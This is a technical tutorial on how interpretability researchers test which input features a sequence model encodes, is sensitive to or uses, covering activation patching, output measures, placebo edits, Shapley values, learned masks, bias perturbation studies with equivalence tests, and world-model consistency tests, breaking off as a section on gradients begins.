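# Finding which input features a sequence model relies on by interpolation and probing

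## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered list of items, such as the words of a sentence, and computes the next item, a label or another sequence. Chatbots, speech recognisers and many programs for analysing DNA use such models. Only some properties of the input affect the output. Identifying them is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers change one property of the input at a time and watch the output. They also interpolate, which means moving gradually from one input or internal state to another, and they probe, which means training a second, small model to recover a property from the first model's internal states. Each method tests something different, and it is easy to mistake the result of one for the result of another.

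### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. We can see how one works with the unfinished sentence "The house at the end of the street was very". Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave this sentence to Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*.

A fixed program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 151,936. Common words like these are mostly one token each. The model then uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a vector of 896 numbers learned in training. This gives each position in the sentence its own vector, and the model's 24 layers process these vectors, one layer after another.

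A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the position of "very", it compares that position's vector with those of the earlier words, gives each a weight, and adds up a weighted mix of what they hold. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position alone and passes its vector through a nonlinear function. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that a layer turns the vector h into a new one in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write, leaving out some rescaling, as:

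h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention also uses the vectors at the other positions. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. At the end of Qwen2-0.5B, it is the embedding plus 48 additions, two per layer. A hidden state, which many papers call an activation, is the vector at one layer and one position.

The model uses the last hidden state at "very" to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), the logits are W·h + b, where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row per token, and b is a vector of constants. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The most likely next token was "quiet" for this sentence and "a" when the last word was "in" instead of "very".

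Older recurrent networks have no attention. They carry one hidden state along the sequence and update it at every item. Barez and colleagues recount that, as early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman traced how such a state moved as a network read a sentence word by word. In speech language models like those Peng and Nuchged (2026) examined in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, an encoder turns the recording into vectors and a projector fits them to a language model, which processes them alongside the embedded words of the prompt. A DNA model can take single letters of the genome, or short runs of them, as its tokens. All these models turn ordered items into vectors, pass the vectors through hidden states, and produce an output from the last of these states, which is all the definitions below require.

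### Encoded, sensitive, used

An input feature is any property of the input that someone can vary, such as a single token, the tense of a verb, the number of times a letter occurs, or the writer's native language. Barez and colleagues instead use "feature" to mean a structure among the hidden states that corresponds to a concept. The distinction between a property and the model's representation of it matters because even an accurate representation shows little about what the model does with it.

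A hidden state encodes a feature if someone can recover the feature from that state, usually with a probe. The output is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature in the input changes the output. The model uses an encoded feature if altering it inside the model, while leaving the input alone, changes the output in the way expected for that feature. A model can therefore use only features that some hidden state encodes, but none of the three claims otherwise implies another. An imaginary model that sorts emails into "urgent" and "not urgent" will show why.

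Suppose a model's hidden states differ according to whether the writer spells "colour" with a u, because the tokens differ, but nothing in the later layers depends on the difference. The states then encode British spelling, but the model does not use it and the output is not sensitive to it. Something similar happens in real models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the trained networks with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. Because the experiment did not alter tense inside the networks, it shows that they did not need tense for the task, which is slightly weaker than showing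 that they did not use it.

Peng and Nuchged altered the emotion information in speech models' hidden states to test whether the models' answers rely on it. Across five models and two collections of recordings, a probe identified the speaker's emotion correctly 75 percent of the time from the hidden state that produced the answer, while the models' answers were right 47 percent of the time. Peng and Nuchged then took pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions, and copied part of the hidden state from one recording to the other. When that part carried emotion but lay outside the directions that feed the answer options, answers changed at most 2 percentage points more often than after copying a random part of the same size. Copying the part that feeds the options increased changes by as much as 36 points. Emotion may still affect the answers through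 directions the researchers did not select.

A model can also be sensitive to a feature without encoding it, at least at a given layer and position. If the email sorter looks up the word "today" in the subject line only in its last layer, changing "today" to "next month" changes the verdict, but a probe on the final position's hidden state a few layers earlier cannot recover the deadline. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) reports a natural case in a small transformer trained to count how often a named letter occurs in a string. Naming a different letter can change the answer, but the hidden state from which the model produces the count has kept the count and largely lost the letter. Any claim that a feature is encoded should therefore specify the layer and position.

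Even when an output depends on a feature and a hidden state encodes that feature, the model may not use that state's copy. The email sorter might store the sender's rank in two places but read it from only one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden values are i + j, i + j + k, and k, with output weights 0, 1 and 0. For the input 2, 3, 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first hidden value encodes i + j perfectly, and the output depends on i and j, but replacing that 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9.

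In the last and least intuitive combination, a model uses a feature but its output is not sensitive to it. For example, suppose an email's length raises the logit for "urgent" by one through one hidden state and lowers it by one through another. The two effects cancel, so a longer email gets the same output as a short one. Altering the representation of length in only one of the two states would change the output.

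### Relevance and irrelevance

A feature is relevant to an output if changing the feature while holding all else fixed changes the output. More precisely, let f be the model, D a measure of the difference between two outputs, and ε a tolerance. The feature is relevant if D(f(x), f(x′)) > ε for some pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in the feature. It is irrelevant over a stated range of changes if D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε for every such pair in that range.

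Relevance is easier to establish than irrelevance. One pair of inputs that differ only in the feature is enough to show relevance if the model's outputs differ. Irrelevance is a claim about every such pair in the set, so even a thousand unchanged outputs don't rule out a change on an untested pair. A claim of irrelevance must therefore state the range of inputs it covers.

Irrelevance can also be defined for hidden states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the behavioural null-space of a computation f over a set X of hidden states as all the vectors v for which f(x + v) = f(x) for every x in X. Enlarging X can remove vectors from the null-space but never add any, so whether a vector is irrelevant depends on X. It also depends on which output is considered, because a vector with no effect on the final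 output may still change what intermediate layers compute.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task, the set of inputs, and how the output is measured. The writer's language may be irrelevant when a model labels an email but decisive when the same model drafts the reply. Length may matter only in emails above 500 words. A rise in the probability of "urgent" from 0.6 to 0.9 is a large change if we measure the probability, but no change if we look only at the label.

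*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's 2023 proposal that a pattern of activations represents a property only if, among other things, the system uses the information to perform a given task. The paper objects that tying representation to tasks makes the resulting statements less general, and so less explanatory. This is a fair objection to a theory of representation, but the narrower claim that a feature affects an output can't be tested without specifying a task.

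### Patching

To test for use, an experimenter has to change a hidden state without changing the input. The standard method is patching: replacing a hidden state during a run with one from another run, or with one that the experimenter has constructed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure, with the recall of a fact as the example:

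1. Choose two prompts that differ in the feature of interest and as little else as possible, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose what to replace: the residual stream at one layer and position, say, or the output of one MLP.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the chosen vectors.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, and at the chosen place overwrite its vector with the saved one.
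5. Let the run finish and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of an undisturbed run.
6. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

If the patch moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced vector carried information about the landmark that later layers use. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source would instead locate where the model represents the language. The experiment also can't detect parts of the model that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that only make the answer a place name. For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results are not evidence about prompts outside the distribution the experimenter sampled.

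The direction of copying also matters. Copying from an altered prompt into a run on the original ("noising") shows whether the original vector was necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the original into a run on the altered prompt ("denoising") shows whether it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose a later component needs signals from both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing while B is still wrong. If either signal is enough, restoring one works and corrupting one has no effect. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70 percent of a lost contribution. So an unchanged output after a patch is weak evidence that the model does not use the replaced vector.

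The result can also depend on how much of the state is replaced. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked models yes-or-no questions about texts that contradict common sense, such as one stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got wrong, they replaced its whole hidden state at layer 27 with the state from a matching question that agreed with common sense, and 57 percent of the answers became correct. Changing the state only along the single direction they had identified with the answer moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The larger effect is hard to interpret because layer 27 is almost at the end of this 28-layer model, so the copied state may contain little more than the other question's finished answer.

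### Measuring the change in output

Three measures recur. The distance between output vectors is the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance: the square root of the summed squared differences. Janiak and colleagues apply it to the final hidden state, just before the logits. The logit difference is the logit of one chosen answer minus that of another, and one compares its value before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions, P before and Q after:

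KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t.

It is zero only when the distributions are identical. A small example has a vocabulary of three tokens, "quiet", "dark" and "a", and three different patches. The distance is between logit vectors, and the logarithm is natural.

| | Logits (quiet, dark, a) | Probability of "quiet" | Logit difference, quiet minus dark | Distance from original | KL divergence from original |
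|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Patch B | 2, 1, 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Patch C | 7, 6, 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 8.66 | 0 |

Patches A and B lower the probability of "quiet" by the same amount, but only A affects the choice between "quiet" and "dark". Patch C adds 5 to every logit, which produces the greatest distance but changes no probability.

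Such disagreements between measures occur in practice. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, as it recalled facts. In one set-up, their ratio for how much the last token of the subject's name stood out was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. Probability exaggerates effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust logit difference most, but a patch that damages the model can look like an improvement on this measure because it weakens all the model's preferences, including a strong preference for the wrong answer. KL divergence measures any change in the prediction, wanted or not, so it suits claims of irrelevance better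 than claims about one particular answer.

### Off-distribution inputs and states

An input or hidden state is off-distribution if it is unlike any that the model meets in ordinary data. A sentence with every second word deleted is an off-distribution input. Patching can produce an off-distribution state even when every value it combines comes from a natural state, as Grant and colleagues prove with a simple geometric example. In their example, the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r in the plane. Patching combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at its top. The resulting point lies r√2 from the centre, about 41 percent further out than the disc's edge. Grant and colleagues also measured three common intervention methods on trained networks, and all three produced states that diverged from the natural ones.

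Whether this spoils an experiment depends on where the stray part lies. If it lies in the behavioural null-space, it doesn't undermine claims about the output. But it can also trigger computations that never run on ordinary data. The output then changes for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works, perhaps in the way the experimenter hoped.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a test for patched states that lie far from ordinary ones. It records a component's states on ordinary inputs, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores a patched state a by its Mahalanobis distance, √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)), which is the distance from the mean in units of the natural spread. By default, it flags scores above 2 and treats a flagged state as harmful if the patch's effect reaches a tenth of the original difference between the runs. However, this distance grows with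 the number of dimensions. If the 896 numbers of a Qwen2-0.5B state followed a Gaussian distribution, an ordinary state would score about 30, so a threshold of 2 makes sense only if the distance is measured along a few directions or rescaled.

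## Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a feature is relevant is to change it and run the model again. Two inputs that differ in a single feature form a minimal pair, a term from linguistics. Let x be the original input and x[i→v] the same input with feature i changed to the value v. The effect of the change is

Δᵢ(x, v) = f(x) − f(x[i→v])

where f is a number taken from the model's output, such as the logit of one answer. One such difference describes one input. To describe the model more generally, researchers average Δᵢ over many inputs, or contexts, and often over several values of v.

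An average can hide an effect whose direction depends on context. Suppose a model scores how positive a restaurant review is, and the feature is the word "not". Adding it to "The food was bad" raises the score by 2, and adding it to "The food was good" lowers the score by 2. The average effect is zero, although "not" matters in both contexts. Averaging the size of the change, |Δᵢ|, gives 2 but loses the direction. It also exaggerates small effects if the model's scores vary at random, because random changes no longer cancel.

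### What to put in the feature's place

Deleting a token changes several features of the input at once. If we delete "house" from "The house at the end of the street was very", the sentence loses its subject and becomes ungrammatical, and every later word moves one position to the left. Any of these changes might explain a different prediction.

Masking keeps all positions in place and replaces a token's vector with a supposedly neutral one, often all zeros. But De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that using zeros assumes the zero vector carries no information. They learn a replacement vector from data instead. Zeros cause more trouble in networks that read DNA or proteins, because these networks take exactly one letter at every position. In *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic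 Masks*, Linder, La Fleur and colleagues (2022) describe two earlier methods that mask with zeros and have to train a new predictor that can handle them, so their explanations concern the new predictor at least as much as the original.

Resampling draws the replacement from ordinary data, so each letter or word is familiar, though the combination may not be. A letter drawn independently of its neighbours can accidentally complete a signal that the original sequence lacked. Averaging over many draws reduces the effect of these accidental signals. For networks that are sensitive to small departures from natural sequences, Linder and colleagues suggest choosing each letter based on its neighbours. Another option is to shuffle the data. *ConfuseNN* (2025) describes ways to shuffle a table of genetic variants that alter statistics known to matter in population genetics. Tests on three published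 networks showed that they relied on these statistics to different degrees.

For text, the most natural-looking replacement is a rewritten sentence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) made an early attempt to automate this in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. They used a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder network that maps a sentence to a region of a vector space and a decoder network that turns points from that region back into sentences. They sampled nearby points to produce 100 variants of each sentence and ran them all through a translation system. They then fitted a regression to predict whether each word of the original translation appeared, based on which of the original input words were present.

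To check the method, the researchers created a false association between "However" and the informal French "tu". They took about 6,000 French sentences that use "tu", put "However" in front of the English versions, and added a million sentence pairs without that word. A translation model trained on this data used "tu" for "However, you might think this is good", and the method traced the choice to "However". Removing the word made the translation formal. The researchers also found that Microsoft's Azure translator chose masculine French forms for doctors and feminine ones for charming dancers when the English didn't specify gender.

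The variants were less controlled than minimal pairs should be. Some variants of "Students said they looked forward to his class" changed only the last noun, but others changed several words at once, as in "Producers said they looked forward to his cities". With many variants, a regression can partly separate the words' contributions, but not when the words usually change together, and it can't remove the effect of an ungrammatical sentence.

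### Placebo edits

Even a careful edit by hand has side effects. Changing "he" to "she" in a medical case changes the patient's gender, but also the tokens, their frequency in the training data, and how well they fit the rest of the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call this a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles several changes. When they swapped the gender words in 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. But it also changed 14.1 percent of its answers, only about seven fewer, when they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same.

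The paraphrase serves as a placebo: an edit that goes through the same motions but should have no effect. For each input x, let x′ be the version with the feature changed and x″ the placebo version. With D as a measure of the difference between outputs, one computes

D(f(x), f(x′)) − D(f(x), f(x″))

and tests whether the average over all inputs is above zero. If it isn't, the experiment gives no reason to blame the feature rather than the editing.

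The two edits should also be about the same size. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens reversed 6 percent of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60 percent reversed 14 percent. Comparing a one-word gender swap with an extensive paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues had another model write paraphrases that changed nearly the same share of tokens as the edit under study.

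The right placebo depends on the task. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) studies AI systems that review scientific papers. One set of edits damages a paper's reasoning. The placebo edits either change 40 percent of the paragraphs to the passive voice or British spelling, or add language errors to 20 percent. A system that checks reasoning should react much more to the damaged reasoning than to the placebo edits.

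A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues added a case with an obvious answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed in 87 percent of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer, did not change it clearly more often than a paraphrase did.

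Paraphrases are an imperfect placebo because any of them may alter the meaning, which would make the baseline for comparison too high. Counting changed answers also ignores the direction of the change. If gender swaps always moved answers one way and paraphrases moved them at random, both could change the same number of answers, and the count would miss the systematic effect of gender. Studies that expect a particular direction therefore need a signed measure.

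### Two features that can replace each other

Changing one feature at a time can miss a relevant feature when the input is redundant, just as patching can miss a vector that the model uses. Two small functions show the problem. Each takes two features, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 if present and 0 if absent. Like "or", min(x₁ + x₂, 1) is 1 if at least one feature is present, while max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) is 1 only if both are, like "and".

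| | Neither present | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both present | Loss from removing x₁ when both are present | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose both features are present at the start. In the "or" function, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time shows no effect, even though each feature would suffice alone. In the "and" function, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so adding up the losses would credit the two features with 2, twice the actual output.

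Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both totals. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in random order, to an input that has none. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, give the standard formula:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over all sets S of features that leave out i.

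Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The term in square brackets is the credit for feature i if the features in S are added before it. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. In the "or" function, x₁ gets credit of 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5. In the "and" function, it gets 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its value is also 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ gets 0.5 in both functions. The values add up to 1 in each case, but they don't distinguish two features that can replace each other from two that are useful only together.

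The difference is visible before the averaging. One can report the two credits separately or compute an interaction:

f(both) − f(only x₁) − f(only x₂) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "or" function and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the "and" function. A negative value means that the features overlap, and a positive value means that each feature depends on the other being present.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since a 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 subsets of words, so most methods sample only some of them. Kariyappa and colleagues use the fact that, in models that predict a sequence from left to right, the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. One run therefore gives an approximate prediction for every opening stretch of the text. Their fastest method credits each token with the change in prediction from the position before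 it, which means it considers only one order of adding the tokens. On the "or" function, it would give all the credit to the feature that comes first in the text, and on the "and" function, all of it to the second. They also propose a slower version that repeats the run with random tokens masked, to approximate the average over orders.

### Masks that keep and masks that remove

Searching for groups of features distinguishes the two toy cases. One can look for the smallest set of features that preserves the output when everything else is masked, or for the smallest set that destroys the output when masked. In the "or" case, the first set contains one feature and the second contains both. The "and" case is the reverse.

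Linder and colleagues work out what this means for messenger RNA, the molecule cells read to make proteins. A cell normally starts building a protein at the three-letter signal AUG. An extra AUG earlier in the molecule can divert the protein-building machinery and reduce production. If there are two extra AUGs and either is enough to reduce production, mutating only one changes nothing. Testing mutations one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. A mask that keeps features would retain one of the two, while a mask that removes features would have to scramble both to eliminate their effect.

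To find such masks, they trained a network called a Scrambler. It reads a sequence and gives each position a score s, which controls how randomly a letter is drawn there:

probabilities of the letters = softmax(log b + s · x)

In this formula, b holds the letters' background frequencies, and x is 1 for the original letter and 0 for the others. If all four letters are equally common, a score of s = 0 gives each a probability of 25 percent. A score of 2.2 raises the original letter's probability to about 75 percent, and a very high score makes that letter almost certain. The Scrambler learns to make the sequence as random as possible while preserving the prediction. For a mask that removes features, it instead learns to destroy the prediction while randomising as little as possible.

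Linder and colleagues tested the Scrambler on Optimus 5-Prime, a network that predicts how heavily cells translate a given RNA sequence. Some test sequences contained an early start signal and a matching stop signal, which reduce translation only in combination. Nearly all the methods they compared found these signals when there was one of each, but the Scrambler often did considerably better when there were several interchangeable starts or stops. One human mutation creates an extra start signal inside a stretch that already represses translation, so the predicted output does not change. Testing single mutations missed that signal, but the Scrambler found it.

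Learned masks can also mislead. If two signals can replace each other, a mask's choice of which to keep is arbitrary, so the one it leaves out may still matter. The Scrambler can find alternatives by searching again with chosen positions excluded. Masks that remove features can disrupt a prediction without revealing much about the biology. On a network that predicts where cells cut RNA, one such mask made the prediction collapse by scrambling scattered Ts instead of the known protein-binding sites.

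De Cao and colleagues had raised a different objection two years earlier. A search for the smallest sufficient input can discard things the model had to process. They trained a small recurrent network to read a list of digits and decide whether, for example, it contained more 8s than 1s. Reducing the list to a single 8 preserves the answer "yes", so the search discards everything else. However, the network gets more than 99 percent of test lists right, which it could not do without counting both digits. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias, because the fact that an input can be dropped does not mean the model could have identified it as unnecessary while reading.

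Their method, DiffMask, therefore chooses the mask from the model's own hidden states:

1. Run the model on the full input and save the hidden states.
2. Give the states up to some layer to small classifiers, which decide for each token whether to keep it.
3. Replace the rejected tokens with the learned vector and run the model again.
4. Train the classifiers to reject as many tokens as possible while the difference between the two outputs stays below a set limit.

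The classifiers could not reject any digits from their embeddings alone, because the embeddings contain no information about which digits to count. One layer later, after the network had combined each digit with the question, they rejected every digit except the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues knew how this network worked, so they could compute how far each method's division of credit among the hidden states was from the correct one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence, was 0.27 for both the exhaustive search and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline), and 0.00 for DiffMask.

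They also applied DiffMask to a 24-layer model that answers questions about a passage. For a question about where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, the classifiers could discard the name of the team's hotel only after 13 to 16 layers. Because the classifiers are a form of probe, this shows only the layer at which the hidden states encode that the hotel's name is not needed.

### Varying one attribute in a prompt

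Most recent single-change experiments on large language models test whether the models treat people differently. The results depend heavily on the controls. MedPerturb, a 2025 study of 100 clinical texts, concluded that changes of gender and style affect models more than they affect human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the study with two Llama models, which answered three yes-or-no questions per text, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language. Yang and colleagues compared these edits with length-matched paraphrases on five measures of change. Only five of the 120 comparisons were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

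Repeating the same prompt would have been too weak a control. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than the paraphrase did.

The same approach did detect a gender effect elsewhere. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and measured the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". Changing a biography's gender to female lowered this difference by about 0.5. If the model were undecided between the two professions, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 percent. Few biographies were that close, since the logit differences had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. The gender swap therefore changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The effect would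 have looked negligible from the answers alone, although the shift in logits was consistent.

Young and Matthews (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments, the larger study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six pain cases of their own and, for most configurations, 50 more written by a clinician. They varied only the patient's race and sex, in eight combinations, and compared the responses with those for a white man. Some prompts stated race and sex, and others only implied them through a name. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models differed much more from one another, with the share of responses that gave the white male patient the higher opioid dose ranging from 6 to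 93 percent.

Using names makes the feature harder to isolate. A single name may have its own associations, so Young and Matthews used at least two per group. They also cite work by Tonneau and colleagues on 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about bias. Young and Matthews's null result does not extend to all medical decisions. In their earlier experiment on emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of decisions in five commercial models. That experiment had no placebo, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to gender.

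### How small an effect a null result excludes

"No significant difference" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the experiment was too small to detect it. One part of the pain study had only six cases. With six cases, the test that Young and Matthews used has 2⁶ = 64 possible arrangements of signs, so the smallest p-value it can give is 2/64, or 0.031. Correcting for seven comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.007, so no effect of any size could have been significant on those six cases. Young and Matthews acknowledge this and base their conclusions on the other 50.

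A useful null result therefore comes with a number. One option is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest average effect that the experiment would probably have found. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detection, it is

2.80 · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and n is the number of independent pairs. If s is 0.4 and there are 30 pairs, the result is 0.20. For a yes-or-no decision, such an experiment would often miss a difference of 15 percentage points.

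An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that an effect is large enough to matter, rather than that it is zero. The researcher chooses a margin m, the largest effect too small to matter, then tests separately whether the data rule out an effect of −m or lower and whether they rule out an effect of m or higher. Passing both tests at the 5 percent level is the same as having a 90 percent confidence interval entirely between −m and m. For example, if the average difference in pain ratings is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15. The effect is then equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.25, but not within 0.10.

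Young and Matthews used a margin of one point on the pain scale, half the change that patients consider important, and every difference in pain ratings fell within it. They call this margin generous and also report tighter ones. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 comparisons were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids was weaker. Their smaller study, of four models run on a local computer, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. In a study of human emergency care that they cite, 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid, and a model could reproduce that 11-point gap in full and still pass.

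Random variation also limits what these comparisons can show, because the models sample their answers and can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs. Young and Matthews measured how often this happened, a rate they call the noise floor, and gave both versions of each case the same random seed where the provider allowed it. They cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of repeated pairs overall and 17.9 percent when it had to decide about controlled substances. If swapping an attribute changes 10 percent of decisions about controlled substances, random variation is enough to explain the change.

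A feature is irrelevant only if changing it has no effect in any case. Even a tight equivalence test bounds only the average effect, and opposite effects can cancel in an average. The largest effect in any single case is therefore worth reporting separately, if there are enough repeated runs to distinguish it from noise.

### Different routes to the same state

In games, puzzles and navigation, the rules determine which differences between inputs should be irrelevant. Two orders of moves that lead to the same chess position, with the same player to move, the same castling rights and so on, permit the same continuations, so a model that has learned the rules should treat them alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests apply to problems that are completely described by a finite list of states and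 the rules for moving between them.

The same-state test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts any continuation after one but not the other. The pair scores 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each token a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. The different-state test takes two sequences that lead to different states and considers the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The score is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after that sequence but not after the other.

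A model needs to pass both the same-state test and the different-state test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a variant of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. The state depends only on the number of discs in each column, not on the order of earlier moves. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 would pass the same-state test perfectly but score 0 on the different-state test, because it treats all sequences alike. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's next move would still be legal in more than 99 percent of states.

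A realistic case used transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes. The state is the current intersection and the destination. A probe was trained to find the current intersection from the models' hidden states. Another test measured how often the models still completed a valid route when random legal turns replaced 10 percent of their choices.

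| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same-state score | Different-state score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two models almost always predicted a legal turn, and their hidden states encoded the location well, but their predictions still depended on the route taken to that location. A probe can decode the same intersection from two hidden states that differ in many other ways, and later layers may respond to those other differences. This seems to matter in practice, since the models that failed both tests also failed to navigate the detours.

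Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in general language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about how three people are seated, but scored only 0.21 on the same-state test, where the two sequences were sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53.

Low scores on this test are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a fixed threshold turns small differences into failures. For example, a legal turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another counts as a disagreement. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried other thresholds and rules. Second, these models learn to predict what comes next, and the past can help with that even when it doesn't affect what is legal. On a map with altered street lengths, the route so far gives clues about which streets are currently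 short, and a good predictor should use them. This second reason is less likely to explain why the model trained on random routes still failed for half the states.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking for a single clear failure. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and had an opponent play against each one. On each turn, the opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Every model replied illegally at least once.

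How often a model made illegal moves depended on its opponent. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when its opponent played the legal moves to which the model assigned the highest probability. Against random legal moves, it did so in 67 percent of games, and against the opponent designed to cause errors, in 97 percent. Testing it against only the first opponent would have suggested a much better grasp of the rules. Finding out whether the order of earlier moves also mattered would require reaching the same position through a different order, because the model might have made an illegal move there either way.

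## Adding up gradients along a path from a baseline

Changing features one at a time takes at least one run of the model per change, which adds up to a lot of computation for long inputs. Computing gradients takes less, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input number at once. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output F changes as the input number xᵢ increases slightly. These rates can be misleading as a list of which features matter.

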